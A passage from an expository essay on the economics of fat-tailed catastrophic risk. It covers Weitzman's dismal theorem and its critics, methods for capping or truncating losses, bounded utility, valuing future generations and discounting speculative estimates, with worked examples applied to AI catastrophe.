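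Another standard method is to choose the maximum-entropy prior, the least informative one that meets the stated constraints. For a positive quantity with a given mean, this is the exponential curve exp(−λs), which puts far less weight on large values of s. Millner concludes that the resulting distribution of y has a thin tail.

The tail is no longer a power law, but if the starting distribution is normal, the new tail falls roughly as exp(−c|y|^(2/3)), which is still slower than exponential. V is still infinite because its formula contains exp(η²s² ÷ 2), which grows faster than exp(−λs) shrinks. For V to be finite, the prior has to fall about as fast as a bell curve whose standard deviation is below 1/η, or 0.5 when η = 2. An analyst who adopts such a prior is claiming to be nearly certain that s isn't much above 1, and Weitzman argues that nobody knows this about the climate.

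The Yale economist William Nordhaus thinks scientists know more than this. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he agreed that the choice of distribution is important but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he added that most of what scientists know about warming comes from physics, so they don't start from total ignorance and then sample. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to estimate an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. If that limit is right, the distribution of warming has no infinite tail.

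The two economists also disagreed about how to combine the 22 studies. Nordhaus argued that averaging their 95th percentiles is correct only if they all use the same data, because independent studies of the same quantity together narrow the range. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that most climate scientists regard the studies as competing models, not as repeated samples from one model. He added that even a 2% chance of more than 6.4°C would be disturbing. Anyone who pools experts' distributions for AI risk has to make the same choice. If the experts' errors are independent, their combined range should be narrower than a typical expert's, but if they hold rival views of how AI will develop, it should be at least as wide.

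A limit on warming doesn't necessarily limit the damage. Millner points out that the usual damage formulas leave people with some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead hits zero at a temperature the planet could reach, V is infinite again, even without a heavy tail.

### Consumption near zero

The theorem also requires an extra unit of consumption to become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus objects that no society behaves this way. If η is above 1, for example, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of an impact is 10⁻²⁰. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

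Weitzman answered that Nordhaus's climate model uses the same type of utility function. If the function fails at the extremes, the model's results also depend on an arbitrary choice. That is a fair reply to Nordhaus, but it doesn't justify the theorem's infinite result. A function chosen for modest losses may work for those and still be meaningless when consumption is near zero. Millner also considers this the strongest objection to the theorem, and suggests utility functions in which risk aversion fades as consumption approaches zero.

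How much the objection matters in practice depends on the amount of data. This can be checked by calculating how much each further proportional drop in consumption adds to V, with η = 2, k = 1 and observations that suggest an s of about 1:

| Observations | Contribution to V as consumption falls |
|---|---|
| 50 | Shrinks below 12% of today's consumption, and grows again only below one 14-billionth |
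| 20 | Shrinks below 8% of today's consumption, and grows again below about one 3,000th |
| 5 | Grows all the way down |

With 50 observations, the infinity comes entirely from consumption levels too low for anyone to survive, so an analyst can reasonably dismiss it. With five observations, the contributions are already growing at levels people could survive, and ruling out near-zero consumption removes the infinity but leaves a large effect.

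Nordhaus also looked for heavy tails in economic history. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per head fell by more than half over ten years in 1.1% of the observations. Suppose that 1/C has a power-law tail with exponent α, so that consumption itself follows a power law and not just its logarithm. V is then finite if η is below α. Nordhaus estimated α at 4.2 from all declines of more than about 15%, but at about 2.3, with a wide margin of error, from the worst declines alone.

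Nordhaus concluded that, with an exponent of 3, V would be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. That threshold appears to be one too high. Nordhaus's condition uses the exponent of the density, but the fitted exponents describe the chance of a decline beyond a given size. For falls towards zero, the density's exponent is one lower. The threshold is therefore 3 with an exponent of 3, and 2.3 with the exponent of 2.3 from the worst declines, which is not far above Weitzman's value of 2. This makes the historical record less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests, although it contains no collapse of the whole world economy and nothing close to zero consumption.

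### The first unit and the total

V is the value of the first unit that people transfer to the future. An infinite V means that they should transfer something, but it doesn't determine how much. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that where V is the right measure, the best total amount to spend on protection is finite.

Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, gives a simple example. Consumption in a century will be the same as today with a probability of 95% and zero with a probability of 5%. Relative risk aversion is 2, and whatever people set aside now is certain to reach the future. The first unit has infinite value because it might go to people who would otherwise have nothing. Once people have set aside 10% of their consumption, though, those survivors would have that 10% to live on, and another unit is worth much less to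 them. If people discount future wellbeing by 0.1% a year, the figures are:

| Share of consumption already set aside | Benefit of one more unit, per unit of cost |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite |
| 1% | About 440 |
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 21% | 1.0 |

The best share is therefore 21%. It is a very large sacrifice, but cost-benefit analysis has no trouble finding it.

Karp's example also counts against Weitzman's suggestion that catastrophe makes discounting secondary. If people discount by 1% a year, the best share falls from 21% to 13%. Doubling the chance of catastrophe to 10% would then raise it to only about 17%. The best share is more sensitive to the discount rate than to the probability of catastrophe whenever the rate is above 0.74% a year.

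In a related objection, Nordhaus argues that the theorem contains no policy. It puts a value on being in a dangerous situation, while cost-benefit analysis compares what happens with and without a policy. For example, if no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, the harm they would do is the same either way and does not affect the choice.

Nordhaus therefore asks whether the best policy stops changing as the analyst considers rarer events. Suppose a building code that allows for the worst earthquake in 100 years keeps houses 100 metres from a fault. If allowing for ever rarer earthquakes raises the distance to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and it never levels off, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance. If the distance does level off, the analysis can still identify a best policy, though the tail may have a large effect on it.

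### When protection is uncertain

Karp's result relies on a transfer that is certain to arrive. Millner regards that as unrealistic for climate policy, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. In Millner's version, society spends a share of its present consumption on cutting emissions. The spending changes the probabilities of different amounts of warming, T, and guarantees nothing. There are three assumptions about extreme warming:

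- Consumption falls as T^(−γ), so a larger γ means steeper damage.
- The probability density of T falls as T^(−g). Spending more on cutting emissions may raise g, which thins the tail.
- Relative risk aversion is constant at η, which is above 1.

The loss of utility then grows as T^(γ(η − 1)). Multiplied by the density, it contributes T^(γ(η − 1) − g) to the expected loss at each level of warming. These contributions have a finite sum only if the exponent is below −1, which gives Millner's condition:

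g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Because g is a density exponent, the same condition written with the tail exponent is α > γ(η − 1). A heavy tail, steep damage and high risk aversion can each make the expected loss infinite.

Nordhaus's climate model uses γ = 2, and a simple physical model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2. The condition then becomes 2 > 1 + 2(η − 1), so the expected loss is finite only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper estimate of the damage curve, where γ is about 6.7, η has to be below 1.15. If η is 2, as in Karp's example, and γ is 2, then g has to exceed 3. This means that the chance of exceeding a given level of extreme warming would have to fall by more than a factor of four each time that level doubled.

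The policy implications depend on whether spending can thin the tail enough. If the condition holds at every level of spending, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. If it holds only above some level, society should spend at least that much. If it never holds, the expected loss is infinite whatever society does, and the only candidate for the best policy is to spend everything. Millner doesn't think the evidence excludes this last case.

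The physics of warming may ensure that the condition holds, though. In a simple model that Millner discusses, a more sensitive climate takes much longer to reach its final temperature, which limits the possible warming at any given date. The condition then holds unless some temperature within that limit would reduce consumption to zero.

Weitzman later stopped taking the theorem literally. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) called the infinite value "an absurd result", since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide. He presented the theorem as a cautionary tale about ignoring the tail and described Millner's overall assessment as fair. He also acknowledged a dilemma, since the answer may depend on the shape of the tail, about which past experience provides almost no evidence.

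### What carries over to AI

Weitzman's 2009 paper lists "runaway computer systems" among a handful of possible disasters comparable to the worst climate change, and suggests that each might deserve its own similar analysis. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" in a similar list. Neither paper analyses AI risk, so what follows extends their arguments.

Weitzman compares disasters by n + k, the combined strength of the data and the prior knowledge. This sum is high for asteroids, because astronomers know about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth, and low for climate change, because nobody has seen greenhouse gases rise this much this fast. For AI it is as low as for climate change or lower, because analysts have few serious incidents to learn from and no physical law from which to estimate how large the next one could be.

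A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose losses from AI incidents follow a lognormal distribution. The median loss is known to be $10 million, and the recorded losses typically differ from it by a factor of ten in either direction. With k = 1, the chance that the next incident costs more than $10 trillion depends on the number of incidents on record:

| Incidents on record | Chance that the next one costs over $10 trillion |
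|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 20 | 1 in 280,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 9 million |
| Unlimited (spread known exactly) | 1 in 1 billion |

The typical recorded loss is the same in every row. The rows differ only in how well the analyst knows the spread, and this changes the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a factor of almost a million. An analyst who estimates the spread from five incidents and then treats it as known will report that chance as one in a billion.

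The expected loss in this example is infinite for any finite number of incidents, even if nobody is risk-averse. A lognormal distribution has a finite mean when σ is known, but averaging over an unknown σ with Weitzman's prior makes the mean infinite. Limits on wealth and population make the true expected loss finite, so the calculation again depends on those limits.

The example may be too optimistic, since it treats every incident as a draw from one fixed distribution. New AI systems can do things that earlier ones couldn't, so 50 incidents with older systems may be worth far fewer than 50 observations of the next one. Weitzman makes the same point about the climate, where the process generating the data is also changing.

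Extinction doesn't fit the theorem nearly as well. In Weitzman's model, consumption falls towards zero while the same people stay alive and need each remaining unit more and more. Extinction either happens or doesn't, and if it does, nobody is left to consume anything. Millner calls it "manifestly absurd" to model zero consumption without a change in population.

If an analyst values each death at a fixed VSL, extinction has a huge but finite cost. As in Bates's simulation, the expected loss then depends only on the mean probability of extinction, which can't exceed 100%, so no prior can make the loss infinite. The expected loss could again be infinite if the analyst also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent, because their number has no obvious upper limit.

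Karp's example doesn't transfer to extinction either, because savings are worthless if nobody survives to use them. Spending on AI safety is valuable only if it makes the catastrophe less likely, so Millner's version, where policy changes the probabilities, is a closer match. Horowitz and Lange add that when the return on an investment is itself uncertain, the analyst has to consider how that return varies with how much it is needed. For AI this is the covariance problem described earlier, since safety measures may work worst on the most dangerous systems.

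The theorem applies more directly to AI disasters that leave survivors in a ruined economy. Their consumption could fall by 90% or 99%, and with η = 2 an extra unit of consumption would then be worth 100 or 10,000 times as much as it is today. The expected loss from such disasters depends heavily on how far consumption could fall before people die and on how likely the deepest falls are.

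## Capping the loss and cutting off the tail

An analyst whose expected loss is infinite, or depends on outcomes nobody could survive, can impose a limit in three ways. Truncation removes every outcome beyond the limit and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Censoring counts every outcome beyond the limit as if it lay exactly at the limit, so the probability of a huge disaster stays in the calculation. Bounding the value keeps the losses and their probabilities the same but changes how bad the analyst considers each loss, so that as losses grow, each further increase counts for less.

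Suppose an AI disaster costs at least $1 billion, and its cost follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8. The chance that the cost exceeds x billion dollars is x^(−0.8), and the mean is infinite. With a limit of H billion dollars, the first two methods give

truncated mean = 4(H^0.2 − 1) ÷ (1 − H^(−0.8))

censored mean = 5H^0.2 − 4

In the third method, the analyst might count a loss of x as x ÷ (1 + x/H). Losses much smaller than H then count almost in full, a loss of H counts as half of H, and no loss counts as much as H.

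| Limit | Chance that a disaster exceeds it | Truncated mean | Censored mean | Mean with bounded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 250 | $12 billion | $16 billion | $13 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $36 billion | $46 billion | $39 billion |
| $82 quadrillion | 1 in 2.1 million | $149 billion | $187 billion | $160 billion |

The highest limit is the value of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million each. Every mean in the table is finite, but the means don't level off as the limit rises. Once the limit is high, each further tenfold increase raises all three means by about 58%.

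The choice of cap can also change which hazard looks worse. Suppose the losses from a second hazard have a thin tail and a mean of $30 billion. Its expected loss is nearly twice that of the first hazard with a cap of $1 trillion, but the first hazard's expected loss is about 50% higher with a cap of $100 trillion.

Simulations rarely reach the highest of these caps, just as they rarely reached the limit on deaths in the earlier example. A typical run of 10,000 draws averages roughly $55 billion, less than a third of the true mean of $187 billion.

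### Truncate or censor?

The right method depends on what the limit represents. Truncation is correct if an analyst learns that disasters above a certain size can't happen, because the probability once given to them then belongs to the smaller ones. Censoring is correct if something stops a disaster once it reaches the limit, as when a self-copying program runs out of vulnerable computers. An insurer can also censor its losses, because it pays no more than the policy limit however large the claim.

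Limits on deaths usually work by censoring, which counts any larger loss as equal to the limit. For example, a virus capable of killing 20 billion people would kill all 8.2 billion. Under censoring, one disaster in 2.1 million reaches the highest limit in the table, where everyone dies. Truncation at the same limit removes those cases, so it gives extinction a probability of zero.

The choice between truncating and censoring also changes the estimated value of a policy. Suppose a safety measure would prevent every disaster that costs more than $1 trillion and have no effect on smaller ones. An analyst who truncates at $1 trillion would value the measure at zero, while one who censors at $1 trillion would value it at $4 billion per disaster, averaged over disasters of all sizes. Raising the cap to $82 quadrillion would increase that value to $175 billion.

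Truncation is common. Most economic models of the climate either ignored uncertainty or cut off the distribution at an arbitrary point. Weitzman notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adjusted the curves in one of its comparisons so that warming above 10°C had zero probability, which biased his own estimate of the 5% tail downwards.

A tiny probability alone doesn't justify cutting off the tail. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman (2011) argues that an analyst may discard a tail only after showing that probability times harm becomes negligible further out. The Pareto example fails this test because H times the chance of exceeding H is H^0.2, which keeps growing as H increases.

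### Limits from physics and population

A physical limit is the most convincing kind of cap, but it may not limit the loss itself. In *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* (2010), Costello and colleagues argued that a maximum possible temperature rise removes the infinite value in Weitzman's dismal theorem. Millner replied that their result depends on the damage function, which converts warming into lost consumption and, in its usual form, always leaves people with some consumption.

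Two damage functions show how much this matters, even with the same limit on warming. Millner reports that Nordhaus's function, in which damage grows with the square of warming, removes 6.5% of output at 5°C. At 12°C, Nordhaus's upper limit for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a curve of this kind leaves 71% of consumption. A curve with Weitzman's steeper exponent of 6.7, scaled to match at 5°C, leaves only 4%. With relative risk aversion of 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth twice as much as it is without warming under the first curve, and about 650 times as much under the second.

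It also matters whether money can make up for the harm. Weitzman compares two formulas that agree at today's level of consumption. In one, warming reduces consumption by a percentage. In the other, it causes separate harm, such as to health or wildlife, that extra consumption can't easily compensate for. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and the analyst doesn't discount future wellbeing. Under the first formula, people would give up 0.4% of their consumption today to prevent 4°C of warming in 150 years. Under the second, they would give up 7.5%.

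No known physical law limits the damage from AI in this way, so the natural limit is the number of people. The cap in dollars then depends on the price an analyst puts on each death. With the lower worldwide VSL of $1 million used earlier, the cap falls from $82 quadrillion to $8.2 quadrillion and the censored mean from $187 billion to $117 billion.

### The shadow mean

Records of past disasters give no hint of the upper limit, because all of the disasters fell far short of it. A power law fitted to the records can therefore have an α below 1, which implies an infinite mean for something that can't exceed the world's population. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb offer a way round this in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflict* (2016). It produces an estimate known as the shadow mean, so called because the largest events that contribute to it have not yet appeared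 in the data. The steps are:

1. Choose the smallest loss to include, L, and the largest possible loss, H.
2. Convert each recorded loss y into a new quantity, z = L − H × ln((H − y) ÷ (H − L)). This hardly changes losses far below H, but z goes to infinity as y approaches H.
3. Fit a power-law tail to the z values, which have no upper limit.
4. Convert the fitted curve back into losses with y = H − (H − L) × exp((L − z) ÷ H).
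5. Calculate the mean of y. It is finite, because y can't exceed H.

With H at $82 quadrillion, the conversion adds only about $6 million to a loss of $1 trillion, but it raises a loss of $41 quadrillion to $57 quadrillion. If the z values follow the Pareto distribution from the earlier example, the shadow means for the three limits are $14 billion, $42 billion and $172 billion. Each lies between the truncated and censored means. With this method, the probability declines gradually near the limit, whereas truncation removes the probability beyond the limit and censoring moves it to the limit.

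In the study mentioned earlier, Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to wars, with the world's population as the limit. Their estimated mean was more than three times the average of the recorded wars. They had centuries of wars to draw on, but nobody can carry out the second step for AI catastrophes, because there are no recorded losses to convert.

Without data, the exponent α is as much of a problem as the cap. With a cap of $82 quadrillion, the censored mean is $787 billion when α is 0.7, $187 billion when it is 0.8 and $53 billion when it is 0.9, and knowing the world's population exactly does not narrow that range.

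### Pricing the loss of civilisation

Weitzman derives a limit from people's willingness to accept risk. He assumes that people die if consumption falls below a floor, D, and gives death a utility of zero. He chooses D to match λ, which he calls a "VSL-like parameter". For an individual, λ is the value of a statistical life divided by the person's consumption.

To find D, set today's consumption at 1 and suppose that a person accepts a tiny extra risk of death, q, in return for extra consumption of λq. The gain in utility is λq, because one unit of consumption adds one unit of utility at today's level. The expected loss is q times the utility of being alive, so λ must equal that utility:

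λ = (D^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (η − 1)

Here η is relative risk aversion, which has to be above 1. Solving for the floor gives

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1 ÷ (η − 1))

Weitzman takes a λ of roughly 100 from studies of individual risks, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption when η = 2. He thinks λ should be much higher for the loss of civilisation or of life on Earth. A λ of 1,000 would put the floor at about 0.1%, so a simulation would have to include losses of up to 99.9% of consumption, far beyond anything in the climate models of the time.

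The same assumptions determine how much people would pay to remove a risk of death. With η = 2, the share of consumption they would give up is

share = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

For a risk of 0.5%, this is 33% when λ is 100, 83% when λ is 1,000 and 98% when λ is 10,000. Multiplying the risk by λ directly, as in an ordinary VSL calculation, would give 50%, 500% and 5,000%.

The formula therefore corrects the simple calculation, which valued avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 for someone with an income of $85,000. With the same VSL, λ is about 118, and if the money had to come from a single year's income, the person would pay 54% of it, or $46,000.

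Weitzman warns that λ may determine the whole result. In the earlier example, analysts learn the spread of future consumption from a few observations, with η = 2, k = 1, no expected growth and no discounting. With five observations, one extra unit of future consumption is worth about 60 units today if λ is 100, but about 780 if λ is 1,000. With 50 observations, the same change in λ raises the value by only a few per cent. λ therefore matters most when there is little evidence about the tail, as with AI. Weitzman worries that such limits replace infinity with "uncomfortably big numbers" that depend on parameters nobody really understands. He defends λ only as better than the alternatives, and hopes at most for accuracy to within a factor of ten.

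### Bounded utility

Weitzman's floor is one way to stop utility from falling without limit. Millner traces the general problem of unbounded utility to the mathematician Karl Menger, who showed in 1934 that for any unbounded utility function there is a gamble whose expected utility is infinite.

In 1974 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a weaker condition is enough for most purposes. If utility rises with consumption, bends downwards (is concave) and has a lower bound, then expected utility is finite for every gamble with a finite expected payoff. The lower bound limits how bad the worst outcomes can be, and concavity stops the best outcomes from making expected utility infinite, because it keeps utility below a straight line. Catastrophes move consumption from today's level towards zero, so they can't make the expected payoff infinite. They can make expected utility infinitely negative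 only if utility has no lower bound as consumption approaches zero. With constant relative risk aversion, utility has a lower bound there only if η is below 1.

The value of an extra unit of consumption needs a stronger condition. It is certain to have a finite mean only if someone with no consumption at all would place a finite value on the first unit, which is never true under constant relative risk aversion. Millner therefore suggests a family of functions known as HARA (harmonic absolute risk aversion):

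U(C) = ζ × (ν + C/η)^(1 − η)

The constant ζ sets the scale and sign, and relative risk aversion is C ÷ (ν + C/η). For large C, this is close to η, but it falls to zero as consumption does. A first unit of consumption for someone with nothing is worth (1 + 1/(ην))^η times as much as an extra unit at today's level. With η = 4, the parameter ν has these effects:

| ν | Relative risk aversion at today's consumption | Value of the first unit, relative to an extra unit today |
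|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.0 | About 4 billion |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Millner calculated the value of a unit of future consumption with η = 4 and an extremely heavy-tailed distribution. The value fell by a factor of about 100 million as ν rose from 0.001 to 1, and changed little after that. Millner concludes that a ν above 1 might be a good choice for fat-tailed risks. But the table shows that at ν = 1, people with nothing would value an extra unit of consumption only 2.4 times as much as people do today, and risk aversion at today's consumption would be well below the 2 that Weitzman considers plausible.

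Evidence about everyday risks can't settle which function to use. Setting η to 2.2 and ν to 0.045 also gives risk aversion of 2 at today's consumption, but makes the first unit of consumption worth about 195 times as much as an extra unit today, compared with 16 times in the table. People's ordinary choices about insurance or wages would look much the same under both functions.

Even so, a bounded utility function might be enough for choosing between policies. Millner relies on a theorem from Graciela Chichilnisky's *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000). If utility is bounded and one policy is better than another, changing what happens in events below some probability threshold can't reverse the ranking. Millner concludes that the dismal theorem is not a problem for policy choice when utility is bounded.

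The theorem doesn't give a value for that probability, however. Suppose one policy is better than another by $4 billion, and losses are capped at $82 quadrillion. An event that affects only one of the policies can't reverse the ranking if its probability is below about 1 in 20 million. A 1-in-2-million chance of extinction is ten times that threshold, so it could reverse the ranking. With a very high cap, rare catastrophes therefore have almost as much influence as they would with no cap.

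### From one person to society

Governments need a value for society as a whole, and bounding each person's utility doesn't necessarily bound the total. Millner shows this with a population in which everyone has the same consumption but people differ in how much they fear losing it. A person's utility is

U(C) = −(v + C)^(−φ)

where a higher φ means more aversion to risk and v is a small positive number, the same for everyone. At zero consumption, utility is −v^(−φ), which is finite for every φ.

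Suppose that v is 0.01 and that the share of people with a given φ shrinks roughly as exp(−φ) when φ is large. If consumption falls to 30% of today's level, the utility loss of a person with a high φ is proportional to (1 ÷ 0.31)^φ, or exp(1.17φ). As φ rises, the losses grow faster than the share of people shrinks, so the average loss is infinite. In this example, the average is infinite whenever consumption falls below about 36% of today's level. Any chance of a fall that deep is enough, even if the probability distribution has no heavy tail.

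Millner acknowledges that the range of φ may have an upper limit. Any real population has a most risk-averse member, so its total is finite, but a few people could account for most of that total. The result also depends on how the analyst compares utility between people. If everyone's utility ran from 0 to 1, the average would also be between 0 and 1.

Nordhaus argued that low spending on asteroid defence shows that society is willing to pay only a limited amount to prevent catastrophes. Millner replies that a small group makes such decisions, and that it is unlikely to include the most risk-averse members of society. This is a reason not to treat small budgets as proof that society cares little about catastrophes.

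### People who would never be born

The limits so far count only people alive at the time of the disaster. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and counting them raises the cap. Suppose that 130 million people would otherwise be born each year for the next million years, and that an analyst values each of those lives at $10 million. Extinction would then cost about $1.3 sextillion ($1.3 × 10²¹), about 16,000 times the earlier maximum.

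In the Pareto example with censoring, 1 disaster in 2.1 million kills everyone. Attaching the larger loss to those cases raises the expected loss from $187 billion to about $600 trillion. Under truncation it stays at $149 billion, because truncation removes extinction from the calculation. The censored mean was about a quarter larger than the truncated mean before, and is now about 4,000 times as large. If humanity's future has no end, the censored mean is infinite again.

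The $10 million figure is also much harder to defend for these people, because people who are never born cannot pay to reduce a risk. Valuing future lives is an ethical judgement about whether it is good for more people to exist.

Discounting restores a cap on the loss. With a constant discount factor d, one birth a year forever counts as d ÷ (1 − d) births today. If d is 0.99, that is 99 births, so all future births count as at most about 13 billion lives, no matter how long humanity lasts.

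| Yearly discount factor for future lives | Future births, counted as lives today | Expected loss per disaster, with censoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 4 billion | $207 billion |
| 0.99 | 13 billion | $247 billion |
| 0.999 | 130 billion | $793 billion |
| 1 (no discounting, a million years) | 130 trillion | $607 trillion |

Discounting future lives is controversial because it treats people as less important just because they live later. Weitzman puts the right yearly rate for future wellbeing somewhere between zero and roughly 1%, and notes that some distinguished economists favour a rate close to zero. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the cap disappears again. One birth a year for ever is worth about 1 ÷ rate, and rates close to zero make that value so large that its average is infinite. If a rate's likelihood is instead proportional to the rate, the average is 200, and future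 births count as 26 billion lives.

Weitzman makes the stronger claim that the expected discounted harm is infinite even when the likelihood of a discount rate shrinks to zero along with the rate. He derives this from a climate model in which warming has a maximum at every date, but the maximum rises over time and the harm grows with the square of the warming.

The proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the quantity being averaged becomes infinite at a single point, where the discount rate is zero and climate feedback is at its maximum, and the average can still be finite. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the expected harm at time t grows only as ln t, while the average discount factor falls as 1/t², so the total is finite. The total would be infinite only if discount rates arbitrarily close to zero kept a substantial likelihood, as they do when all rates are equally likely.

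An analyst could remove the infinity in that case too, by setting a minimum discount rate or a final date. Weitzman mentions 0.1% a year and 200 years as examples, and warns that the answer then depends on the limit. For a loss of $1 billion a year forever, with all rates between the minimum and 1% equally likely, a minimum of 0.1% gives an expected present value of $256 billion and a minimum of 0.01% gives $465 billion. In this example, reducing the minimum rate by a factor of ten less than doubles the answer.

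The other approach is to change how the analysis values additional people. Millner compares three rules:

- Average utilitarianism looks only at the average wellbeing of the people who exist. The number of future people doesn't raise the cap at all, but adding someone whose life is not worth living can count as an improvement if everyone else is even worse off.
- Classical utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing. A large enough population can then make up for almost any fall in the quality of life, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion.
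- Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing before adding up. A new life counts as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above that level.

Millner prefers the third rule. If future people would have an average wellbeing of 10 and the critical level is 8, each of their lives counts for a fifth as much as under the classical rule. In the undiscounted example, the expected loss falls from about $600 trillion to about $120 trillion. If the critical level is 10 or more, future generations add nothing to the loss from extinction, which is again capped at the value of the people alive today. A critical level between 0 and 10 reduces the loss but doesn't cap it, so an endless future would still make it infinite. An awkward consequence of the rule is that the birth of a person whose life is worth living, but below the critical level,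 counts as a change for the worse.

A critical level has more effect on disasters that leave survivors in poverty. The rule multiplies wellbeing by the number of people, and few people can survive when consumption is close to zero, so the worst outcomes get less weight than they do in Weitzman's model. Suppose the surviving population is proportional to C^θ when consumption C is very low. The expected loss is then finite if θ is above η − 1. With η = 2, this requires the population to fall by more than half each time consumption halves. Millner thinks this is very likely near starvation, but only a bounded utility function would guarantee a finite expected loss for every possible risk.

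## Changing the weight given to extreme scenarios

An analyst can leave the losses uncapped and change how much weight the least likely ones get. Whether this is reasonable depends on which probability is small.

The total risk of an AI catastrophe may be several per cent, but a single project changes that risk by far less. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) cites surveys in which specialists typically expect an effective project to cut existential risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $1 billion. At one basis point per $1 billion, a $10 million project would lower the risk by one in a million, such as from 5% to 4.9999%. Critics who call AI safety work a bet on tiny probabilities mean this reduction, while supporters who reply that 5% isn't tiny mean the total risk.

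Suppose that this project has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion lives, and that the same money could save 1,000 lives for certain. The project would save 8,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

### Shrinking speculative estimates

Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, shows how such reasoning can go wrong. A stranger threatens to harm a huge number of people by magic unless the victim hands over $10. The stranger can name a number of people large enough that paying has the higher expected value, however small a probability the victim gives the threat.

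Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate is only one piece of evidence, and that the analyst should combine it with a prior based on experience of projects in general. The review site BeerAdvocate did something similar by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88.

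If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, the adjusted value is an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

adjusted value = (m/τ² + x/s²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/s²)

Here m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and s is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose projects of this cost have an average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 500 lives. If the estimate of 8,000 lives has an error of 8,000, the formula shrinks it to 31 lives. A claim of 80,000 lives with an error of 80,000 shrinks to 3. The mugger therefore loses credibility faster than the threat grows. The certain 1,000 lives don't shrink because they have no error, so the project estimated to save 8,000 is better only if its error is below about 1,300 lives.

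This result depends on the prior having a thin tail. Under a normal prior, a project that saves 8,000 lives is practically impossible, so almost any evidence for one must be a mistake. The table compares three priors that differ only in shape, with the same error for each. The analyst is 90% sure that each estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth. This kind of error can't turn a benefit into a harm, so only the positive half of the normal prior matters.

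| Prior for lives saved | Estimate of 8,000 shrinks to | Estimate of 8 million shrinks to |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 500 | about 690 | about 1,100 |
| Lognormal, median 500, σ = 1 | about 1,800 | about 18,000 |
| Pareto, minimum 500, α = 1.1 | about 3,600 | about 2.5 million |

Saving 1,000 lives for certain is better than the project under the normal prior but worse under the other two. With the Pareto prior, any estimate far above the minimum is multiplied by the same factor, exp(−(α − ½)s²), where s is now the standard deviation of the error's logarithm. The factor is about 0.31 here. Because it doesn't fall as the estimate grows, a mugger can still persuade the victim by naming a bigger number, unless the victim also trusts bigger claims less.

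GiveWell acknowledges that the prior is hard to justify. For a deworming charity, it could be based on other deworming charities, on health charities, or on everything people do to help others. Records of ordinary projects also provide little evidence about the tail, for the same reason that moderate losses provide little evidence about extreme ones. Shrinkage only corrects bad estimates, so if the chance really is one in a million, as in a fair lottery, the 8,000 should not be adjusted.

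Another reason to shrink estimates is that the option that looks best among many tends to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains it for charitable giving. Suppose ten projects would each save 1,000 lives, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 500. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1,770 on average, so a funder who picks that project should expect it to save fewer lives than estimated. With a hundred projects, the highest estimate will average about 2,250. Rougher estimates are more likely to come out on top, so speculative work on AI may head a list of projects partly because its estimates are rough.

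Shrinking every estimate towards the right prior removes this bias. But Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) questions whether this Bayesian remedy solves the problem. One reason for doubt, shown in the table, is that two funders who agree on everything except the tail of the prior could choose opposite projects.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A blunter rule is to treat probabilities below some very small threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting. The AI project is worth nothing if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, but the full 8,000 lives if it is 1 in 10 million.

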